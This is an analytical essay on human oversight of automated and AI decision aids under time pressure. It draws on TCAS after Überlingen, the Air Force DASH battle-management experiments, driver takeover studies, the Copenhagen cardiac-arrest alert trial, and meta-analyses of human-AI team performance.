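Controllers have a matching duty once a pilot reports an advisory. They must stop trying to change that aircraft's path, and they are no longer responsible for separating it from others until the pilot reports returning to their instructions. This duty existed before the collision but did not help, because it begins only when the pilot reports. The Tupolev's crew never reported their advisory, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it. Until a pilot reports, a controller can unknowingly contradict the advisory.

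One remedy is to show advisories on the controller's screen, as the BFU recommended in 2004. Some countries now do this, but ICAO has set no rules for how controllers should use the information. The display would have given the Überlingen controller much of the information he lacked, provided he was looking at it.

Engineers had already developed a change to the TCAS software that would make it reverse its orders more readily when a crew disobeyed. According to Eurocontrol's simulation, the change would have reversed the orders over Überlingen and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had reacted properly. Version 7.1 of TCAS, published in June 2008, allows such reversals when one aircraft is following the other up or down. It also replaced the order "adjust vertical speed" with "level off". Some pilots had responded to the old order by climbing or descending faster.

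Pilots still do not always follow the advisories. According to a Eurocontrol guide from December 2017, about 25% of responses were inaccurate. An inaccurate response can still be in the right direction, so this does not mean that a quarter of crews do what the Tupolev's did. In a near collision close to Bern in June 2011, more than seven years after the rule took effect, one crew followed their advisory at first, then switched to a controller's contrary order. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, according to a summary of a Swiss report reposted by Squawk7777 (2013), a member of an online pilots' forum.

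Pilots get little practice responding to advisories, which occur about once in 1,000 flying hours on short and medium routes and once in 3,000 on long ones. A long-haul pilot who flies 750 hours a year would get one about every four years. Airbus offers an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre, which should remove slow and clumsy responses but also gives the crew less time to notice a reason to refuse the advisory.

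### Testing the case for machine precedence

The usual argument for giving TCAS priority over the controller is that TCAS has fresher data, nobody has time to discuss who is right, and everyone knows the rule.

The premise about data is well supported. TCAS recalculated every second, whereas the aircraft drew more than four kilometres closer between updates of the Zurich radar picture. TCAS also takes account of the order the other crew is getting. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, which contributed to a collision over Brazil in 2006. But in such a case it issues no order, so the question of which order takes precedence does not arise.

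The German investigators gave a further reason, which the FAA quotes. TCAS issues an advisory only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed or are not working well enough. So if the controller and TCAS disagree, the controller has probably already missed something. Early versions of TCAS did issue many needless advisories, but a needless climb usually just moves an aircraft a few hundred feet and causes some disruption, while missing a necessary one can lead to the loss of two aircraft.

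Lack of time is a good reason to have a fixed rule, but it does not show whether the rule should favour the controller or TCAS. Suppose the rule had been that a controller's order always overrides TCAS. The Tupolev's crew would have descended, as they did. The Boeing's crew had no order from the controller, so they would have followed TCAS and descended too. Both crews would have obeyed the rule and still collided. TCAS issues its orders in matched pairs, while a controller speaks to one crew at a time. So as long as TCAS is switched on, only a rule that favours it gives both crews orders that fit together.

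Not everyone knew the rule in 2002. More people know it now, but the Bern incident shows that people can know the rule and still not follow it when a controller is giving orders. Better software cannot ensure that everyone knows the rule, because that depends on the people and not the machine. If only one of two crews accepts the rule, following it can take that crew straight into the other aircraft, as happened to the Boeing.

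If a learned system took over the role of TCAS, the crew would have no more time to check its orders than they have now. Pilots could also learn to follow its orders over the controller's. But two TCAS units give compatible orders because both follow a common standard, and separately trained systems would need an equally firm guarantee that their orders would be compatible.

Fresh data would not be enough reason to trust an order from a learned system. It is nearly enough with TCAS, which calculates its orders from distance, closing speed and altitude by known steps. Eurocontrol could rerun those steps after the collision and confirm that both units had worked as designed. A learned system could have equally fresh data and still produce a wrong conclusion with high confidence. A disagreement would also no longer suggest that the controller had missed something, since an unfamiliar situation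 could cause the system to give a wrong order while the controller was handling the traffic correctly.

Such a system should take precedence over the controller only if, when the two disagree, it is right more often and does little harm when it is wrong. Its overall accuracy would be a poor measure of this, because the two would agree in most encounters. TCAS did not have to be tested in the same way, because engineers could inspect its rules and work out in advance what it would order.

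## How much time the human needs to check or take over

Five seconds are enough for a pilot to respond to a TCAS order partly because the precedence rule requires him to follow it, so he does not have to work out whether it is right. If a machine does not yet warrant that kind of precedence, a person has to check its output before it takes effect. A person also has to take over the decision if a machine fails. The time budget has to be long enough for an official to do either.

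### The time budget as an inequality

Checking a machine's proposal takes four steps. The official notices that there is something to decide. She works out what is happening and what the machine proposes, then compares the proposal with whatever else she knows. Finally she acts, which includes getting the ruling to the people who must carry it out. The machine's own computing time comes out of the same budget, so she can finish only if

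*machine's time + noticing + understanding + comparing + acting < time budget*

Take a battle manager who has 60 seconds to assign an aircraft to a threat. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Seconds spent on | Original system | Faster machine | Faster machine and clearer display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's computation | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Noticing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding | 25 | 25 | 12 |
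| Comparing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Acting | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 67 | 54 |

The human official's own steps take 65 seconds, so with a budget of 60 seconds she couldn't check the machine's answer in time even if it came instantly. Making the machine ten times faster still leaves her seven seconds late. The clearer display cuts her steps to 52 seconds, which lets her finish in time with the faster machine. With the clearer display and the old machine, she would need 72 seconds. Speeding up the machine is enough by itself only when the human's steps already fit within the budget.

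The actual time needed can be shorter or longer than this sum. A controller who has been following the traffic may form her own view while the machine is still computing, and then only has to compare the two. But officials vary in how long they need. If the time allowed is just enough for the typical official, it is too short for about half of them, and for the typical official on a bad night.

### The DASH experiments

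The US Air Force has mainly measured the machine's share of the decision time. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second and third, six companies and one military team built software to help battle managers with simulated combat problems.

DASH 2, held that summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the machines gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. After two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate as the people.

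Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the series, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". It might, for example, match a target with a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud. He partly blamed the short preparation time, and he thought people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He also gave smaller numbers, with the machine producing ten options in about eight seconds and the operators producing three in 16 minutes. That is about three times as many options, not 30 times. The official figure may count output over a whole session, but the release includes no explanation.

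In DASH 3, that autumn, the software drew up whole courses of action, which for a bomber might include its route, refuelling and the suppression of air defences. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from the Air Force's public affairs staff, reports that the machines took under a minute and the people about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best system's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human ones. The article does not give the other systems' scores or explain how the Air Force judged viability.

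Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the comparison favoured the machines in several ways. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company behind the 97% tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its software could use them. Drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

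The 97% also does not show that the developers had fixed the fault Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people entered effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Still, the gap between 97% and 48% is hard to explain away entirely. Real emergencies are also unfamiliar and stressful, which gives an advantage to software that keeps using every line of a briefing. The fair conclusion is that the best tool, given carefully prepared data, planned faster and with fewer errors than people working at a disadvantage.

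Neither official account gives a score for the human and the machine together, which is strange, since DASH 2 ended with demonstrations that compared human-only teams with human-machine teams, and the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork. Nobody can work out the joint score from the separate ones. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes an experiment on recognising objects in road traffic within six to ten seconds, in which people paired with software did worse than the software alone. A pair could also do better if the operator catches the machine's bad plans and leaves its good ones alone. But that takes time, and the published DASH figures do not include how much the operators needed.

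### What human approval consists of

Suppose a crew would have come up with three options, and a machine offers 30 times as many. At ten seconds each, the crew's three options take 30 seconds to check and the machine's 90 take 15 minutes. Claude estimated 16 minutes for the operators to write their own plans, so checking all the machine's options would use up almost all the time it had saved. At the same rate, an officer would need nearly 17 hours to check the 6,000 solutions that one DASH 2 tool produced in an hour.

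Ten seconds is probably too little time anyway. The plan may look sensible at first, and to catch the error Claude described, the officer has to know what kind of sensor the weapon uses, find out the weather over the target, and recognize that the sensor is unsuited to it.

The officer doesn't need to check all 90 plans. She needs one that works, and if 97% of them do, she could pick one at random and do better than a crew whose own plans worked 48% of the time. That is a good reason to use the software, at least where its success rate holds up outside the experiment. It is a weaker reason to call the result a human decision, because if the software ranks the plans and she looks only at the top three, it has excluded the other 87 without her knowing what they were.

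Her approval can then mean different things. She may test the chosen plan against her own information and be ready to reject it. She may look only for a few known faults, such as a weapon that is useless in cloud. Or she may press the button because the clock is running and the last twenty plans were fine. An official record could show the same approval in all three cases. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker", and added that the available decisions were arriving "faster and faster". As decisions arrive faster, the human can still formally make every final decision but has time to examine less of each one.

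Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). If a computer takes over a decision because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, the person cannot check in real time that it has decided correctly. She can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. That is enough for some purposes. An officer can decide whether a strike on a particular building is lawful and worth the risk without redoing the fuel calculations. Claude seems to have had this kind of judgement in mind when he said that a human must decide "this is the right thing to do". But the time budget has to cover this judgement too, and a plan's viability score does not measure whether the strike is lawful or worth the risk.

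An approval step should therefore specify the human's task and the time for doing it. In the worked example, the battle manager with the faster machine and the clearer display has 31 seconds left to compare plans after the other steps. At ten seconds each, she can check three plans. If the machine gives her 90 plans, she can check only one in every 30, and the system's designer should say what will replace the checks she cannot make.

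### Taking a decision back

Checking keeps the official in touch with the problem. Taking over a decision that the machine had been making is often harder, because she has not been following it. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". She may not know what the machine has just done or which of its readings are still good, and she has to find out before she can decide.

Bainbridge described how industrial plant operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to step in when the automation fails doesn't get that time, and the failure probably means the process is behaving unusually.

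In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of a simulated expert system, then made the system fail. People who had been working with more automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less well what those facts meant. So putting more data on the screen will not necessarily help someone understand the situation well enough to take over.

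Endsley later called this pattern the "automation conundrum". It resembles the lumberjack effect. Better machines still fail less often, so the pattern is not a reason to keep bad ones.

The best measurements of takeover time come from automated driving, where a car steers itself until it asks the driver to resume. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the means in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or doing another visual task. They were quicker in urgent situations, after some practice, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration.

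An average like this is easy to misuse because most of the experiments presented an emergency, and drivers hurry when they have to. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues found that drivers who got five seconds' warning reacted faster than those who got seven, but generally handled the situation worse. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control in their own time. The fastest took just under two seconds and the slowest more than 25. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6.1 for those who had been reading.

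Touching the wheel is also only the start of a takeover. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues report that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off for their steering to become steady. A designer who allows the average of three seconds gives drivers time to put their hands on the wheel, but perhaps not to understand what is going on around the car.

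These figures come from drivers, mostly in simulators, so they give only a rough scale for officials. They still rule out some takeovers. A tennis umpire can take over the calls for the next point but not the call that the system has just missed. A pilot with a TCAS order has plenty of time for a simple climb but hardly enough to work out from scratch where the surrounding traffic is. An emergency dispatcher can take over a call from a machine, though the patient then waits longer for help. Most of the drivers also had the great advantage of being asked to take over. An official whose machine fails without warning must first notice the failure, which can take longer than the rest of the takeover.

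### Whether the skill is still there

Even if the official has time to take over, she will be working without the machine, perhaps for the first time in months, and her skills may have declined. A medical study has found signs of such a decline in people who work with a machine-learning system.

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Once it was introduced, doctors had the software for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, counting how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into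 cancer.

| | Examinations | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without the software fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the software to point out growths and looked less carefully when they didn't have it.

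The study cannot establish that, because it compares two periods and other things changed between them. The centres went from 795 examinations to 1,382 in the same length of time, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The last row of the table is also hard to explain by lost skill alone. Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, and one would expect the software to make up for most of the lost skill. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Some loss of skill within three months is plausible on this evidence, but its size is unknown.

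Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

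This is a problem for officials, whose work is mostly of the second kind. A dispatcher, for example, has to build a picture from a frightened caller's description and notice when part of it doesn't fit. In the inequality, lost skill increases the time needed to understand and compare, so an official who could have taken over in time when the machine was new may be too slow three years later. A test of takeover time on the day a system goes into service won't detect this slowdown.

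### The Qatar–Switzerland penalty

A disputed penalty at the 2026 World Cup looked to many viewers like a human official taking over from the AI. On 13 June, in Santa Clara, California, Qatar's goalkeeper, Mahmoud Abunada, ran into the Swiss midfielder Remo Freuler in the 14th minute, and the referee gave Switzerland a penalty. Replays suggested that Freuler had been offside just before, in which case the penalty should not have stood. The video assistant referee (VAR) checked the footage and let the penalty stand, and Breel Embolo scored. The 3D animation that should have shown viewers why Freuler was onside never appeared.

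In *Fifa admits offside system glitch during Switzerland goal decision against Qatar*, Harpur and Corrigan (2026) report that FIFA explained about three hours after the match that a "brief technical outage" had prevented the system from generating the animation. FIFA said that the outage did not affect the VAR, who had followed the normal procedure, and that the VAR's lines did not show an attacker offside either when Manuel Akanji crossed to Embolo or when Embolo headed the ball to Freuler.

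On this account, only the picture shown to the public failed, not the system used to decide. A person would have had to check the call anyway. FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026) says the tournament's system sends clear offsides straight to the officials on the pitch, so that an assistant can raise the flag at once. Sports Illustrated's *FIFA Facing Further Scrutiny After Familiar Controversy* puts the limit for an alert at ten centimetres. Freuler's margin was below that, so the decision went to the VAR for a manual check.

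Other accounts differ. Sky Sports' *World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that the automated technology itself ruled Freuler onside. A column in the Indian newspaper Mint says that the offside system went down and that someone drew the published lines by hand. Newswav's *FIFA says no offside before Swiss penalty but viewers don't see lines* reports that the former Norway striker Jan Aage Fjørtoft suspected the officials had forgotten to check the second moment. It also reports FIFA's assurance that the VAR saw the correct lines. FIFA's statement does not say how those lines were made. If the tracking data behind them had also been missing, the VAR really would have taken over from a failed machine. But nobody has produced evidence of that, and FIFA is the only party in the dispute that knows directly what the VAR saw.

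The incident was therefore more a planned handover than a takeover. The system handles the clear cases and leaves the close ones to a person. VARs avoid much of the trouble that drivers have because they judge close offsides regularly and stay in practice. But they also get the hardest cases, in which a slightly misplaced line can reverse the decision. They can manage this because the game has stopped. Here Abunada needed lengthy treatment and the penalty was not taken until the 17th minute, so the check had far more time than a tennis umpire or a pilot gets.

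It is less clear whether the VAR was right. The Mint column assumes he was, but Sports Illustrated found that Freuler looked offside even in the still images FIFA released, which included the lines.

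## When to follow the machine, and when not to

An official who has time to check a machine's rulings can still make them worse by rejecting correct ones. She improves on the machine only if she corrects more errors than she adds. In the best outcome, called complementarity, the human and the machine together do better than either would alone. This occurs in experiments less often than one might expect.

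### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose the machine is right with probability *a*. The human sees its output and ends up right with probability *c* when the machine is right, and with probability *w* when it is wrong. The pair is then right with probability

*a·c + (1 − a)·w*

An official who always follows the machine has *c* = 1 and *w* = 0, so the pair is right exactly as often as the machine. She improves on it only if the errors she corrects, *(1 − a)·w*, outnumber the correct outputs she spoils, *a·(1 − c)*. Rearranging gives the condition

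*c > 1 − w·(1 − a)/a*

The table assumes that *w* = 0.5, so she corrects half of the machine's errors.

| Machine's accuracy (*a*) | Errors she corrects in 1,000 rulings | Correct outputs she can afford to spoil | *c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 of 100 | Fewer than 50 of 900 | 0.944 |
| 0.97 | 15 of 30 | Fewer than 15 of 970 | 0.985 |
| 0.99 | 5 of 10 | Fewer than 5 of 990 | 0.995 |

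The Air Force reported that 97% of the plans from the best tool in DASH 3 were viable. At that rate, an officer who corrected half of the tool's bad plans would still make the results worse overall if she also replaced one in 60 of its good plans with a bad one.

So a more accurate machine is harder for the human to improve on. Suppose an official has *c* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.5. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the pair is right 90.5% of the time. If the machine improves to 97% and her *c* and *w* stay the same, the pair reaches about 93.7%, which is better than before but more than three points worse than the machine alone. Her *w* may also fall, because the remaining errors are probably less obvious and she has fewer chances to practise spotting them.

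When the human is more accurate than the machine, the pair has to beat her score instead, and she has plenty to correct if the machine is often wrong. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose each machine error she corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each error she adds. With *a* = 0.97 and *w* = 0.5, she then needs a *c* of only about 0.845 for her check to be worth having. This is the best argument for a human check on a very accurate machine, but it depends on the machine's errors being worse than hers. An official who wrongly rejects a TCAS climb order can do as much harm as any fault in the software.

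### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of such a pair, using real dispatchers and a machine-learning model, at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre. The model monitored emergency calls and recalculated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. Above a set threshold, it could put an alert on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alert, but those who heeded it were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

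Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 5,242 calls that had triggered an alert. The dispatcher saw the alert in about half of them, and the system suppressed it in the rest. The researchers excluded 4,588 calls, mostly because the Danish register of cardiac arrests showed no arrest, which left 654 calls in which the patient was in cardiac arrest and the model had detected it.

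| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). The paper's table gives 93.7% for the first figure, but 296 out of 318 is 93.1%. The alerts did not speed the dispatchers up either. They recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after a visible alert and about 22 seconds after a hidden one.

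Because the model was right in all 654 calls, 93.1% is an estimate of *c* for this kind of call. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even following every alert would have added only 9.5. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit of two or three points. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on the calls without them.

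The model looks stronger across all 169,049 calls it processed. It detected 85.0% of the arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%, but about 82% of its alerts were false. Overall accuracy is useless for comparing the two because only 1,110 of the calls concerned an arrest, so a system that never raised an alert would have been right 99.3% of the time.

### Whether the dispatchers were wrong

Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have recognized 54 more arrests if they had obeyed every alert, but the dispatchers can be blamed for at most 22 of these. The figure of 54 matches the total missed in both groups, 22 with the alert on the screen and 32 with the alert suppressed. In writing of "missing compliance", Blomberg and colleagues lean towards the view that the dispatchers should have followed the alerts, although they also want a model with fewer false alerts.

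Obeying every alert would also have sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more patients who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. A dispatcher should therefore obey every alert only if missing an arrest is at least 28 times as bad as sending a full response unnecessarily.

Many people would accept that trade-off. A patient in cardiac arrest will die without quick help, and the extra responses come to about three a day in a region of 1.8 million people, a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. Following the alerts would also have led dispatchers to recognize the other arrests about 20 seconds sooner. But the trial did not measure how many of the 54 patients would have survived, or what would have happened to other patients while the physicians' vehicles were out, so the figures don't show whether the dispatchers made the right choice.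 A dispatcher is correct to think that an alert is probably false, but may still do best to act on it.

The model was already in service in 2018, and a current one might do much better. If a new model found the same arrests with half the false alerts, needless responses would fall to about 14 per arrest. But little evidence has been published. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Silva, Pretto and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies published up to June 2025, lists only three on recognising arrests or starting the emergency response, and Blomberg was the first author of two of them.

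### How time pressure changes reliance

Under time pressure, an official may follow the machine because she can't check it, or keep her first idea because she has no time to reconsider.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with logic puzzles in which people used rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. Simulated AI advice named the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half marks for acceptable answers, the advice was 70% accurate. Some participants saw it along with the puzzle, and others only after giving a first answer. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second clock for each puzzle.

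In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed sessions, and time pressure did not significantly increase overreliance. But after a timed session, people kept working quickly in the untimed ones, so the untimed sessions were a poor comparison. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either under time pressure throughout or without it. In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people copied.

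| | Accuracy, untimed and timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed and timed | Overreliance, untimed and timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 0.41, 0.59 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 0.36, 0.44 |

Time pressure made people copy more bad advice when they saw the advice at the start, but it also made the advice more valuable. It lowered accuracy by 15 points without advice and by only three with it. When people's own judgement gets worse and the machine's doesn't, relying on the machine is sensible, even though they will copy some errors they would otherwise have caught.

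On average, these pairs did better than either partner alone. Under time pressure, with the advice shown at the start, they scored 0.74, against 0.70 for the machine's advice alone and 0.51 for people without it. When Swaroop and colleagues split the timed participants by how often they copied bad advice, only the half who copied less beat the machine significantly. The split is partly circular, since copying fewer errors raises the score. But people's behaviour in the first half of the session also predicted who would beat the machine in the second.

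Many officials have less than forty seconds to decide. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and judged again without seeing the faces. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its verdicts raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by copying it every time. By the formula, their *c* was at most 0.855, whatever their *w* was, so they gave a wrong final answer on at least 14% of the pairs that the system got right.

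Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they saw for two seconds and 14.8% of those they saw for ten. Hua and colleagues point out that first answers were worse after two seconds, and so clashed with the system more often. The extra changes may therefore be a reasonable response to knowing less. Participants did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when they had less time. But the system made only two errors at each speed, and accuracy after a wrong verdict fell more in the two-second trials, by 44% of its starting value compared with 31% in the ten-second trials.

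Results from other experiments are mixed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that, in a raw comparison, average reliance on AI advice in a pathology task rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, the aid slightly lowered accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. Time pressure lowered it more, from 90.4% to 83.7%.

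Two further studies seem to conflict on advice that arrives after the human has formed a view. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter time hurt performance only among people without an aid, which suggests that those with one used it well. Cao and colleagues (2023) also gave advice after a first answer. According to Swaroop and colleagues, people in that study usually relied on the advice less when they had less time to update their answer, while less time to study the problem had no consistent effect.

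The two results are compatible if the effect of time pressure depends on which step it shortens. Someone who has barely seen the image has a weak first answer and good reason to adopt the machine's, while someone who has seen it properly but has only a second to reconsider will tend to keep her answer. A real emergency can shorten both steps, so a deadline may not make officials more likely to follow the machine.

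### Instant false advice

In a May 2026 preprint, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues had 17 people watch a simulated drone flight in poor light through a virtual-reality headset. Participants had two and a half seconds to classify each object on the ground as a target or not, and a coloured marker showed them the AI assistant's verdict. One version of the assistant answered immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the other took about a second longer and was right 90% of the time.

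| | Instant assistant | Slower assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right (*a*) | 78% | 90% |
| People right when it was right (*c*) | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People right when it was wrong (*w*) | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Pair right, worked out from the formula | 79.0% | 87.4% |

Baker and colleagues overstate their result when they interpret the 50.2% as "blind compliance" caused by the speed of the advice. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who followed every false verdict would have been wrong every time, but the participants were still right on half of them. The slower assistant was more accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of timing and accuracy. The methods section also leaves unclear what differed between the blocks, giving the assistant in one passage and workload in another.

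The individual scores come from people's actual responses, but all the team results are simulated. The researchers combined the answers of people who had worked alone, as if they had voted together. In these simulations, groups of eight scored 74.1% with instant false advice and 100% with slower false advice. People who see the same false cue tend to make the same mistake, which a vote cannot cancel out. The simulations illustrate this real danger, but they are not evidence of how eight people would behave if they could talk to each other.

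The last row of the table shows how overrides affected overall accuracy. People did better with the slower assistant, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but they still scored below its own 90%. People with the less accurate assistant scored one percentage point above its 78%. Even that small gain may not be complementarity, because the preprint gives no score for people working without an assistant.

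### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

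Combinations of people and machines did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) when people chose among fixed options, as most officials do when they make a ruling. An organisation can therefore truthfully report that a machine has improved its staff's decisions even when the machine would have done better without them.

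The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one study, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In the same study, people scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on that task.

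Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine. The error rate is consistent with this, since an AI that misclassifies 27 birds in 100 leaves a knowledgeable person many errors to correct. If he is right, training that makes officials better at the task could improve the pair's performance more than telling them to trust the machine either more or less.

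These results may not hold for decisions made in seconds. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the experiments by type of task, AI and participant, and by several other features, but not by how much time people had. In the preprint of their paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), they note that many experiments measured only overall accuracy, and they ask researchers to also report completion time and the consequences of different errors. A human-AI pair that is slightly more accurate but 20 seconds slower would count as a success in most of these experiments but could be a failure in emergency dispatch.

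In more than 95% of the combinations, a human made the final decision after input from the AI. The average is therefore weak evidence about arrangements in which the machine rules first, as in tennis, or in which a player appeals to it, as in baseball. Differences between the experiments, rather than sampling error, also accounted for 97.7% of the variation in results, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular control room.

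A fair objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned whether they had been right. Officials who work with the same machine for years may get to know its weaknesses if somebody tells them how their cases turned out.

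The losses could be larger under time pressure today. The puzzle and face-matching experiments found that people without help get worse when they have to hurry, and machines have improved since June 2023. Both make it more likely that the machine is better than the person, and the combinations lost most in those cases. This is an inference from the older experiments, and nobody has shown it by repeating them with current systems and a time limit.

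### Whether two deciders beat one

People often argue for keeping a human beside the machine because two deciders will catch more errors than one. That happens only if the two make different errors and the human can tell, in the time available, when the machine is wrong.

Suppose the machine is right in 90% of cases and the human, on her own, in 80%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 2% of cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 98% of the time. If instead the human is wrong in every case where the machine is wrong, both are wrong in 10% of cases, and even someone who always knew which to believe would be right only 90% of the time.

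Real human-machine pairs fall somewhere in between, because some cases are hard for both. Hua and colleagues made their simulated system err on pairs of faces chosen from those a real face-recognition network had been least certain about. The numbers they report imply that people were also less accurate where the system needed correcting, with their own first answers right on at most about 57% of those pairs, compared with 65% overall.

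The overlap is even larger if all the human's information comes from the machine, as with the air-defence operator who sees only its classification of the target. The overlap is smaller for a dispatcher, who hears the caller herself and can ask questions.

It is harder for people to tell when the machine is wrong. In the alien puzzles, each recommendation came with a reason that people could check against the rules on the screen, which may be why many made such good use of bad advice. The face-matching task gave them nothing similar to check. Participants who had been guessing switched to the system's answer in 30% of all trials when it was right and in 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been certain switched in 6.7% of trials in both cases. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they include trials in which the person already agreed with the system. But they suggest that people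 were responding to their own uncertainty and had little sense of whether a given answer was wrong.

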